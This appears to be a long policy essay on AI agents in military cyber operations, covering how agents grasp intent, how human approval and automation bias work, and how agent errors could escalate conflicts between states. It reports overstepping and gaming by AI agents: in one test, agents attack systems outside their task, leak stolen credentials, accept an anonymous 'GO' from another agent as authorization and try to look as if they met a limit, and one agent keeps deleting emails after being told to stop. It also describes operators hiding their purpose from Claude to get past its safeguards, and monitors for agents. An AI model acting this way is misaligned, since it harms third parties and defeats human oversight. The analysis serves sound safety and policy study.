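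An agent that passed on the full purpose of its task would give each sub-agent a reason to stop at the company's network. Nichols, whose hobby agents buy underpriced computer hardware, says that people can convey intent to agents, which he learned by failing and refining his approach. His experience is encouraging, but a bad purchase only costs him some money, so an operation against a foreign ministry would need much stronger evidence that agents can understand intent.

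Soldiers, like AI agents, often don't know the full purpose of a task. Armed forces share secrets on a need-to-know basis, so a soldier guarding a bridge may not know why it matters. But soldiers usually know that information is missing and which officer to ask. If two secret operations could interfere with each other, someone higher up can see both and keep them apart. Soldiers also share years of training and unwritten custom with their commander, which helps them guess what an order leaves out. An agent has read about hospitals and the laws of war, but it may know little about its commander or that week's negotiations.

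Agents can also differ from soldiers in whose orders they accept. A soldier would probably not treat an anonymous note that reads "go" as permission to attack. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent paused because it had no authority to harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, calling the message an "authorization". OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no right to give them.

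Soldiers can also be held responsible. Nichols notes that people, unlike agents, become answerable when they accept a position. A soldier who thinks an order is illegal therefore has a personal reason to hesitate that an agent lacks, though fear of punishment doesn't always stop soldiers from following bad orders.

OpenAI has some evidence that better instructions help. After the incident, it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. Attacks on systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, we can't tell how much the instructions contributed. The original instructions had presented the limit as a condition for passing, which may partly explain why agents tried so hard to look as if they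 had met it. Explaining the reason for a limit might make agents less likely to treat it as part of a game, though nobody appears to have tested this separately.

### What context costs

A commander could give every agent the full background, but each additional agent that knows a secret is another way for it to leak. If the neighbour captured the ministry agent's instructions, the neighbour would learn what the government feared and when it hoped to have an answer. Tomašev and colleagues argue that civilian tasks that need a lot of background also expose more private information, while tasks that need none can go to less trusted agents. The agents in the OpenAI incident exposed other people's secrets by posting stolen credentials on their message board and copying private data from Hugging Face into public datasets.

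Knowing the context may also lead an agent to refuse a task. Some of the OpenAI agents read the message board and rightly declined to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". In a lawful operation, a commander might see the same behaviour as a malfunction and be tempted to tell agents less. GTG-1002's operators did this when they hid their purpose from Claude. But an agent that knows too little to object to an operation probably also knows too little to notice the hospital.

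Too little context can also cause refusals. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, because the material looked the same whether it came from an attacker or an investigator. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines. Telling the commercial models who was asking might not have helped, since an attacker could have made the same claim.

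Giving agents limits without the reasons for them resolves part of the conflict between context and secrecy. The agency could give the sub-agent a list of the systems it may touch without mentioning gas or the talks. A list of forbidden systems is riskier. If it includes the maintenance company because another unit is already inside, anyone who captures the list knows where to look for that unit. The agency could instead require the agent to check with a central office that knows about all operations before entering each new system. The office would answer only yes or no.

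But each question an agent asks takes time and creates traffic that a defender might notice. Agents built to stay silent, like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE, often could not ask, so the people who launch them would also have to decide which secrets the agents carry.

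## How much a human approval controls

When an agent asks for approval before it acts, a human reviewer rejects some of its bad proposals, and the agent carries out the rest. How many bad proposals the reviewer rejects depends on what they see, how much time they have, what they can check without the agent's help and what consequences they face for refusing.

Suppose agents working for a cyber command propose 1,000 enemy systems to disable, and 100 of the proposals are wrong, perhaps because the system belongs to a clinic. Four reviewers with ten hours each have 2.4 minutes per proposal. If they catch half of the errors, they approve 50 wrong proposals. If they see only the agents' summaries and therefore catch a fifth, they approve 80.

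Adding four more reviewers would double the time available to review each proposal, but they still wouldn't learn about the clinic if the summary left it out. Reviewers can also err by refusing too many proposals. Refusing all of them would stop every error, but it would also block the 900 sound proposals.

### What the reviewer sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the approval screen matters. Eighty unpaid volunteers reviewed requests from an AI agent doing office work. Each decided on 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, a request that looks harmless unless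 the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

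Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of linking the steps is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the linked version.

At these rates, reviewers in the invented example would let through 55 wrong proposals and refuse about 75 sound ones if they saw only a short description. With the best screen, they would let through 24 wrong proposals and refuse about 128 sound ones. Real reviewers might well do worse, because half of the requests in the experiment were bad, which gave the volunteers reason to be suspicious. In the example, only one in ten is bad.

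A summary can mislead even when nobody has attacked the agent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study of 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a language model often omitted critical details or contained errors. This supports Davidovic's argument that whoever selects the evidence largely determines the decision.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

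Experiments on automation bias in security settings began before language models were widely used. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

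Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is not always a mistake, so these rates measure how readily people defer to AI, not how often it misleads them.

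A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), distinguishes between following right and wrong AI advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task, and the study compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

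The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They changed their answer almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. Their training may explain this, but so may the timing of the surveys, because the civilians took theirs three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

The study also reports under-reliance on the AI. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. I suspect these figures are too high, because they seem to include rounds where the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer.

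Each of the 702 civilians had five easier rounds, and about 45% of those rounds included AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, close to the study's total of 1,592. Someone who keeps a correct answer after the AI agrees with it has not rejected the AI's advice.

Military accidents are better evidence that people both reject correct machine output and rely on incorrect output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. In 2003, errors in the automated identification system of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the organisation's established practice was to default to the automated settings.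 Training that only warns crews against trusting machines could prevent accidents like those involving the Patriot, but it could also make crews more likely to reject correct output, as the Vincennes crew did.

### What repetition does

The aircraft task had ten rounds, while each reviewer in the invented example faces 250 proposals. Evidence on longer sessions comes mostly from programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This proves little by itself, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

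In a more worrying test, the website Hyrax reports, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it used its data to justify replacing manual review with the classifier as the default. A programmer may also be less careful than an officer approving an attack. But if the four reviewers also stopped only 5%, they would let 95 of the 100 errors through.

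In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security analysts who delegate more to language models say they worry less about false alarms and more about missing attacks because they rely too heavily on the models.

A more accurate agent can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a better agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 proposals, and its reviewers relax and catch only a fifth of the errors. They then spend 40 hours catching two errors, and eight get through. That is still far fewer than the original 50, so the better agent is worth having.

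### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported that Israel's military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as potential targets. Their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, one reviewer could approve 1,800 people in ten hours. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

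Later evidence has weakened the claim about review times but has not settled it. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, judge that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this judgement briefly in a footnote, rely on one newspaper's reporting, and give no measured review times.

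If they are right, whoever set the confidence threshold had much of the control. A commander who accepts weaker evidence sends more wrong names to the reviewers. In the invented example, if 200 proposals were wrong instead of 100, reviewers who caught half would let 100 through instead of 50, even if they worked carefully. A low threshold and hasty reviews could occur together, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

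### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system and those who built it.

In the invented example, an investigator who asks why the clinic lost its computers will find a reviewer's name beside the approval. The record may not include the names of the officer who assigned only four reviewers or the designer who chose to show them a summary.

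*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) discusses two related problems. A "responsibility gap" arises when people and machines share a decision in a way that obscures who is responsible. "Agency laundering" means distancing oneself from a questionable act by blaming the algorithm. Both can occur in the same case. For example, a commander might blame the agent and its supplier might blame the human approval, which would leave the reviewer who gave that approval with nobody else to blame.

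Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real risks of military AI come from how people use it and sometimes over-rely on it. The experiments partly support this, but the argument makes it easy to blame the reviewer for a problem someone else created. A fair test would be whether a careful person looking at the same screen for the same 2.4 minutes would have caught the error. A reviewer who had the original evidence and enough time to check it, but didn't, deserves some of the blame.

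The prospect of blame also affects what reviewers do. Psychologists have found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make refusing easier. But in a headquarters that prizes speed, a reviewer may have to explain every refusal and no approvals. Tomašev and colleagues describe an "authority gradient", a term from aviation for differences in rank or experience so large that junior people do not voice their concerns. A junior analyst may be similarly reluctant to contradict an agent that the commander trusts. The experiments provide little evidence about these pressures, because cadets who rejected the advice did not delay a real operation.

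### When to take back control

A person could let an agent run and take over when the risk grows, instead of approving each action. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this choice with two states. In one, a human directs the work with AI help and decides how much effort to spend on checking. In the other, the AI works autonomously, which costs less but leaves only a small automatic safeguard. Each handover has a fixed cost, and the model also penalises unstable results.

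In the model, each error temporarily raises the risk of more errors, and checking weakens this effect. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, then make another wrong diagnosis based on the misleading result. In two sets of agent logs, accounting for earlier errors improved predictions of later ones, although one of the test sets contained only 52 errors.

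If the controller knew the true risks, the best switching rate would be:

*switching rate = (value of the other state − value of the current state − handover cost) ÷ urgency cost*

The "value" of a state is the expected benefit, minus costs, of continuing the project from that state. The urgency cost sets the penalty for switching quickly. The switching rate can't fall below zero or rise above a set maximum. The controller therefore switches only if the gain in value exceeds the handover cost, and it switches sooner when the gain is larger. With the paper's handover cost of 0.20 and urgency cost of 0.30, a gain of 0.50 gives a rate of 1, or an average wait of one unit of time. A gain of 0.80 halves the wait.

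A real supervisor would not know the true risks, so Yan and colleagues trained an algorithm to decide from the record of past errors whether the AI or the human should be in charge. In simulations, it did better than leaving either one in charge throughout. When work started under AI control, the human was in charge 46% of the time at the baseline setting. This rose to 74% when errors triggered further errors one and a half times as strongly as at baseline, and fell to 1% when the effect was half as strong.

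The fixed cost of human control mattered just as much. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline cut the human's share from 76% to 14%, and errors rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per run. By this logic, an armed force short of analysts would supervise less and accept more errors.

The model assumes that the supervisor learns of every error promptly, and it leaves out emergency stops and networks of agents. It also treats the human as costly but reliable, so it doesn't account for the tired reviewer who catches 5% of dangerous commands. Finally, it adds harm and progress together on one scale, so later good work can make up for a loss, which may suit a software project but not an attack on a clinic.

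### Making approval count for more

One remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its individual requests, and infers that they read the plans more carefully. They may also reject plans because they prefer another approach. Grouping the 1,000 proposals into 50 plans would give reviewers 48 minutes for each 20-proposal plan. But if the errors were spread at random, about 88% of the plans would contain at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰), so reviewers would need to be able to reject individual proposals within a plan.

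Independent evidence can more directly show a reviewer what an agent's summary leaves out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what an agent does and where its files came from, without relying on the agent's account. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions automatically, it cut harmful actions from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Such a monitor could not have revealed that the military's record of the Minab school was out of date. A reviewer would have needed a recent satellite image and time to look at it.

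A commander can find out whether reviewers are catching errors by planting some. If reviewers caught 10 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be from about 27% to 73%. With 100 planted errors and 50 caught, the range narrows to roughly 40% to 60%, but reviewing them takes about a tenth of the reviewers' time. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but someone has to reliably remove them before the agent acts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends reducing automation bias through training, design and better processes, and planted errors could be part of all three.

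Commanders can also set limits in advance, as Army Cyber Command's governance board does when it decides which tasks agents may do unsupervised. Such limits help only if they determine whether an action goes ahead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a different Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money and deleting files. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve each action.

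This seems to be because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under the rules. A military board that wrote "ask the operator" beside every difficult case could get the same result.

Being able to halt an agent helps when errors cluster, because stopping it after the first error may prevent the rest. The stop mechanism has to work from outside the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and continued when she told it to stop. Someone also has to notice the problem in time. GTG-1002's agents reached several operations per second, and at that rate an agent can take dozens of actions in the ten seconds a person might need to react.

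### When waiting does more harm

Approval takes time, and in some situations waiting for it does more harm than the errors it prevents. Suppose an intruder reaches another computer on a network every minute, and a defending agent asks to isolate the first one. If nine other requests are ahead of it and each request takes 2.4 minutes to review, the answer comes after 24 minutes, when the intruder has reached about 24 more computers. Isolating the wrong computer might have interrupted one employee's work for an hour. For an air-defence crew with one minute before a missile arrives, a late approval has the same effect as a refusal.

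To decide whether to wait for approval, a commander can multiply the chance that the proposal is wrong by the share of errors that reviewers catch and the harm an error would do. The result is the harm that review is expected to prevent, which the commander can compare with what the delay would lose. If reviewers catch only 5% of errors, approval prevents very little harm but still causes the full delay.

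The case for speed is much weaker when the urgency comes from a schedule. The Vincennes crew believed they were under attack, and their quick action killed 290 people. In the invented example, nobody was attacking the reviewers and most of the 1,000 systems would still be there the next day, so a commander could have given the reviewers another ten hours.

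## How an agent's action can escalate a conflict between states

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side intensifies a conflict by taking an action it did not expect the other side to treat as escalation. The United States and Iran avoided a wider war after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner by mistake. An AI agent's mistake inside a rival's military network could be harder to contain, because the rival may take it for a deliberate attack.

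The danger is greatest near nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state would use to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) distinguishes inadvertent escalation to nuclear use from deliberate escalation and accidental use. In deliberate escalation, a state uses nuclear weapons as part of its strategy. In accidental use, nobody chose to use them, and a failed safety mechanism or a misunderstood order might be the cause.

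### When spying looks like an attack

Suppose a state finds foreign software in the network that connects its leaders to its missile units. The software may only be copying messages, but the state would need time to work out what it can do, and the weakness that let in a spying tool could also let in a destructive one. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) argues that this discovery would alarm a state in a way that a spy satellite does not, because the state would know that some of its defences had failed.

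The pressure to escalate is probably strongest when the target can't tell in time what the intrusion is for and already fears for its nuclear forces. China and Russia worry that the United States could disarm them in a first strike, so they might feel pressure to use their weapons before losing them. But Acton thinks escalation is possible even if only one of these conditions holds. A state that was sure the software was only spying might still worry that the stolen data would help an enemy destroy its missiles. The United States is more confident than China or Russia that its forces would survive, but it could still interpret an intrusion as a sign that the other side was about to launch.

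An agent can make it harder for a defender to tell the purpose of an intrusion. GTG-1002's agents were spying, but they also tested attack code and created a hidden account for later use. If agents did the same on a missile network, the defender could easily think they were preparing to sabotage it.

### Spillover into nuclear systems

An agent can also reach a nuclear system even if no one intended it to. Strategists call nuclear and conventional forces "entangled" when they share satellites, communications or other equipment. The United States has early-warning and communications systems that serve both kinds of forces, and Acton writes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has delivery systems that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on entangled targets in a conventional war, according to the Carnegie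 Endowment for International Peace (2018).

Spillover happens only when the attacker overlooks or ignores a connection between systems and the target interprets the result as an attack on its nuclear forces. The agent that mapped the energy ministry could have checked whether the maintenance company served hospitals. But states keep secret which relay stations carry their nuclear orders, so even a careful agent might be unable to identify them.

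Schneider expects the risk to depend on the shape of the network. If a state sends its conventional and nuclear messages through the same few hubs, an enemy in a conventional war has good reason to attack one, and inadvertent escalation becomes most likely. Separate hubs remove confusion about what each hub does, but that greater certainty may tempt an attacker to strike first. Networks with many small, separate parts resist attacks best but are the most expensive and least efficient. These hypotheses come from network theory and have not been tested in a nuclear crisis.

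### Automated defences and wrong suspects

Two automated defences could escalate a conflict before either state's leaders have met, but only if at least one is allowed to act outside its owner's network, for instance by disabling the computer that an attack came from. The other may then detect a new attack and respond with an attack of its own. Software that only blocks connections or isolates computers would not cause this, however fast it is, because it affects only its owner's network.

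The evidence that an agent's action can escalate a conflict between states is mostly analogy. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading systems wiped out around a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. The market recovered, and stock exchanges can suspend trading for everyone, whereas two hostile states have no shared way to halt their agents.

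A state can also blame the wrong enemy. Acton gives an example from February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq and discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. In a crisis, there is usually an obvious suspect and little time to investigate, as there was in this case. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that AI agents make attribution harder and more susceptible to machine-generated false signals.

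A state may not know that its own agents carried out an attack. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that the agents were its own. A leader accused on the first day of such an attack would deny it in good faith, then appear to have lied when the truth came out.

A leader who knows that an agent's act was unintended may still be unable to prove it. The best proof would be the agent's orders and a log of its actions, but sharing these could reveal how the agent got into the rival's systems. The rival might also doubt that the log was genuine, because any state caught spying has a reason to blame its software.

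### One crisis, hour by hour

These paths can combine, as in this hypothetical case. Two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a dispute over a strait, and both have warships nearby. State A wants to know how long B's ships can stay at sea.

| Hour | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An officer in A approves an agent's plan to copy fuel records from B's naval supply network | The officer, by asking what else uses the network and blocking access to anything outside it |
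| 1 | The agent follows the records into a communications centre. A's planners do not know that the centre also serves B's missile units | An operator in A, if the agent must ask before entering a new system |
| 2 | B's defensive agent finds the intruder and isolates part of the centre, which cuts one of the missile units' three links to the capital | An operator in B, by restoring the link and isolating less of the centre |
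| 3 | A's agent tries again through computers in a third country, and B's agent disables those computers | An operator on either side, by halting the agent |
| 4 | B's duty officers see foreign software and a lost missile link. An AI summary reports a probable attack on nuclear communications | An analyst in B, by checking what cut the link |
| 5 | B's leader sends mobile missile launchers out of their bases to protect them | The leader, by waiting for the analyst or calling A |
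| 6 | A's satellites see the launchers move. A's leader, who has never heard of the fuel operation, puts nuclear forces on alert | A's cyber command, by telling the leader about the operation |
| 7 | The leaders speak. A's leader says that an agent went too far, and B's leader asks for proof | Either leader, by reversing a military step before the proof arrives |

B's own defensive agent had cut the missile link, so an analyst who checked what had cut it could have ended the crisis at hour 4. People could have made many of the same mistakes without AI. A human hacker might also have entered the centre, and B's officers would still have feared the worst. Delegating decisions to agents made the most difference between hours 1 and 3, when they entered a shared system, cut a nuclear link and disabled computers abroad without human review.

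One question would have been enough to stop the operation at hour 0, but by hour 7 a leader has to lower an alert while the other side's launchers are in the field. However, the officer at hour 0 had the least reason to expect a nuclear crisis. Acton recommends that senior officials decide on potentially escalatory operations, and that the president decide on any that would directly affect another state's nuclear systems. Such a rule could easily have failed to cover this operation, because on paper it concerned fuel.

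### Why cheaper operations raise the total risk

The number of operations matters as well as the risk of each one. In the calculation below, a crisis means a serious spillover that the target misreads and that the two sides then fail to de-escalate:

*expected crises a year = operations a year × chance of serious spillover × chance of misreading × chance that de-escalation fails*

All of the figures are invented.

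| Case | Operations a year | Spillover | Misreading | De-escalation fails | Expected crises a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few operations | 100 | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Ten times as many | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Ten times as many, each less likely to spill over | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Ten times as many, with less time to clarify | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 20% | 0.4 |

If one operation in 10,000 causes a crisis, 100 operations a year will cause one crisis a century on average, and 1,000 a year will cause one a decade, even though each operation is no riskier. A state that used cheap agents to run ten times as many operations would have to make each one ten times safer to keep the total risk the same.

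Real operations vary far more than this, and many never come close to a military network. The chances also rise during a crisis, when rivals are more likely to misread an intrusion and governments most want intelligence. If 1,000 operations use copies of the same agent, one flaw could cause several spillovers at once.

### The record of restraint

States have attacked one another's computers for decades and have seldom fought over it, which is the best evidence against these fears. According to Healey (2022), no state had responded to a rival's cyber attack with physical force as of March 2022. Even NotPetya did not lead to a war. Cyber operations can also replace violence. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) discusses how the United States answered Iran with a limited cyber operation instead of airstrikes during a confrontation in June 2019.

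Experiments support this. In 2019 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published a study of "firebreaks", thresholds between kinds of weapons that people hesitate to cross even when the damage is the same. *Responding to Uncertainty* summarises their finding that the public was less willing to support retaliation for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Slides by Schneider, published by NSI (2018), describe a survey of this kind with nine scenarios of an attack on an American power plant. The scenarios varied the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the effects, such as economic damage or deaths.

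Schneider's 2026 review covers datasets of cyber incidents, studies of cyber operations during conventional wars, war games and surveys. She concludes that cyber operations do not correlate with more violent crises and sometimes stabilise them. She has run war games, including one with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a study of emerging technology and nuclear stability. In the Texas National Security Review's interview *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), she said she had been convinced that uncertainty would be the main path to war. In her games, uncertainty about cyber operations instead made players anxious and slowed them down.

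The reason for the firebreak is less clear. Kreps and Schneider suggest that cyber attacks stir less emotion than more visible uses of force. But *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that people react similarly to cyber and conventional terrorism, and that researchers have found support for retaliation when a cyber attack causes casualties. If emotion explains the firebreak, it might not hold after an agent's error kills people.

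The record also lacks the most important case, cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, written during the Biden administration, points out that nobody had experience of this. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations release pressure in calm periods but destabilise acute crises, when mistakes are more likely and feedback loops leave leaders fewer choices.

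Thirty years without a crisis also can't rule out a small risk. If crises occurred at an average rate of one a century, the chance of seeing none in thirty years would be about 74%. At one a decade, it would be about 5%. The record is therefore good evidence that the rate has been below one a decade, but it can't show that the rate would stay that low if the number of operations rose tenfold.

### Whether the reasons for restraint survive delegation

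Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* attributes the limited escalation from past cyber operations partly to human operators calibrating them carefully and to states being able to pause, redirect or abort them. Delegating operations to AI agents weakens these safeguards most directly. For example, the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to report back as little as possible, and a commander can't easily recall an agent that does so. The article predicts that states will remain reluctant to escalate. It treats frequent operations against military systems, by agents whose failures people don't understand well, as the greater concern.

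States will probably still be able to deny their operations, but deniability may not always help limit escalation. A government that can't be sure who attacked it can decline to respond without looking weak, and agents may make this easier. But uncertainty also makes it easier to blame an innocent state, and a government that routinely denies its operations will have trouble convincing a rival that one of them was an accident.

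The effects of cyber operations have been limited partly because good ones are hard to prepare. Schneider cites Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who argue that cyber operations are cumbersome tools of coercion because access is hard to create and maintain. Lindsay (2019) likewise says in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear command systems are hard to get into remotely. The Zero Energy results suggest that agents are reducing this difficulty, at least on networks that nobody is watching. Other limits depend less on labour. The physical effects are often short-lived, and rivals rely on some of the same civilian networks, so a destructive attack can hurt the state that launched it.

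Delegation may also weaken restraint by making leaders more confident. Players in Schneider's games became more confident when she gave them cyber capabilities, and she thinks current AI models have a similar effect on their users. If an enemy manipulated the data behind a model's answer, leaders could act on what she calls "misplaced certainty". She has not yet published research on this link.

As a young officer in South Korea, she watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. A more experienced colleague could tell her which sensors tended to malfunction at certain hours, so she could doubt one track and believe the rest. She told the Texas National Security Review that with today's many combined sensors, she would have to believe everything or nothing.

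### How smaller wars draw in great powers

Agents may also operate in wars between smaller states whose patrons have nuclear weapons. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break this route into four factors:

*risk of great-power war = rate of smaller conflicts × rate at which great powers join opposing sides × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of successful de-escalation)*

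In the South China Sea, for example, Chinese pressure on Philippine vessels could trigger the defence treaty between the Philippines and the United States.

Kempkey and colleagues do not put numbers into the formula, but an invented example shows how much the last factor matters. They cite a count of 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946. Suppose great powers back opposing sides in 10% of these conflicts, 5% of those cases produce serious pressure to escalate, and diplomats defuse that pressure 99% of the time. The result is about 0.003 great-power wars a year. If diplomats succeed only 95% of the time, the rate is five times as high, about 0.015 a year.

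The Cold War is both the main evidence for this model and the main objection to it. None of its dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the pressure to escalate was high and that people managed it, sometimes only barely. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and people had to assess each one before dismissing it. In their view, leaders coped because they could talk directly, had hours to decide, recognised each other's nuclear red lines and kept some distance from the forces they sponsored.

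AI could erode several of these protections. An autonomous weapon might attack a great power's forces by mistake, and fabricated videos or messages could make leaders distrust what they hear. But proxy wars may themselves have made direct war less likely by letting great powers compete without fighting each other, and a record of zero wars is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that this route is "somewhat likely" to become more dangerous, though the increase may be small.

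### Threats that work by giving up control

The leaders in the cases so far have wanted to keep control, but in a nuclear confrontation a leader might gain by giving it up. A threat to launch nuclear weapons at another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the launch decision to a computer makes the threat more credible, since a computer won't take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to. They compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

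The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, to make sure it could retaliate. Once activated, the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation could also support aggression. In September 2023 they gave 800 British adults a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against its forces. Some participants read that President Vladimir Putin would make the final decision to launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. The second group put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the first. In the second group, 20% strongly opposed NATO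 using missiles or aircraft against Russian forces, compared with 10.9% in the first.

Members of Parliament responded differently. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, although on average they did not find it more believable. The paper suggests that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates. That would fit Schneider's finding that uncertainty makes people cautious, although here the caution would reward the aggressor.

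Participants in the experiment were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the launch system was on. But a real government would struggle to prove that it had turned on such a system, because showing the code to an enemy could expose a weakness, and a government without one would have a reason to bluff. The effect was also modest, since between 42% and 47% of the public in the first survey still supported crossing the red line.

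Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building systems that can launch nuclear weapons without human approval. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on, whereas a fully automated system might have launched a nuclear strike in response.

### How AI could help in a crisis

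AI could also give leaders some of the time and information they lack. Acton worries that investigators may need longer to understand an intrusion than leaders have to respond to it. At hour 4, B's analysts could use a model, as Anthropic's investigators did, to trace the lost missile link to their own defensive agent. They would need to check its answer against the centre's records, because another AI system had just indicated that they were probably under attack.

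Better warning could also help prevent escalation. Schneider expects AI that combines data from many sensors to maintain a usable picture of the situation when some of them fail. A leader who still has that picture is under less pressure to assume the worst. Kempkey and colleagues think that AI tools for early warning and communication could offset or even reverse the damage disinformation does to crisis management, if governments deploy them in time.

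An agent's log might help a leader show that an act was unintended. METR could tell from the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents that they knew they were exceeding their task. A government would be much less willing than OpenAI to open its records, especially to a rival. But it could design its agents to keep a separate record of their orders and limits, which it could share without revealing how the agents broke into a system.

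## What AI models choose in simulated crises

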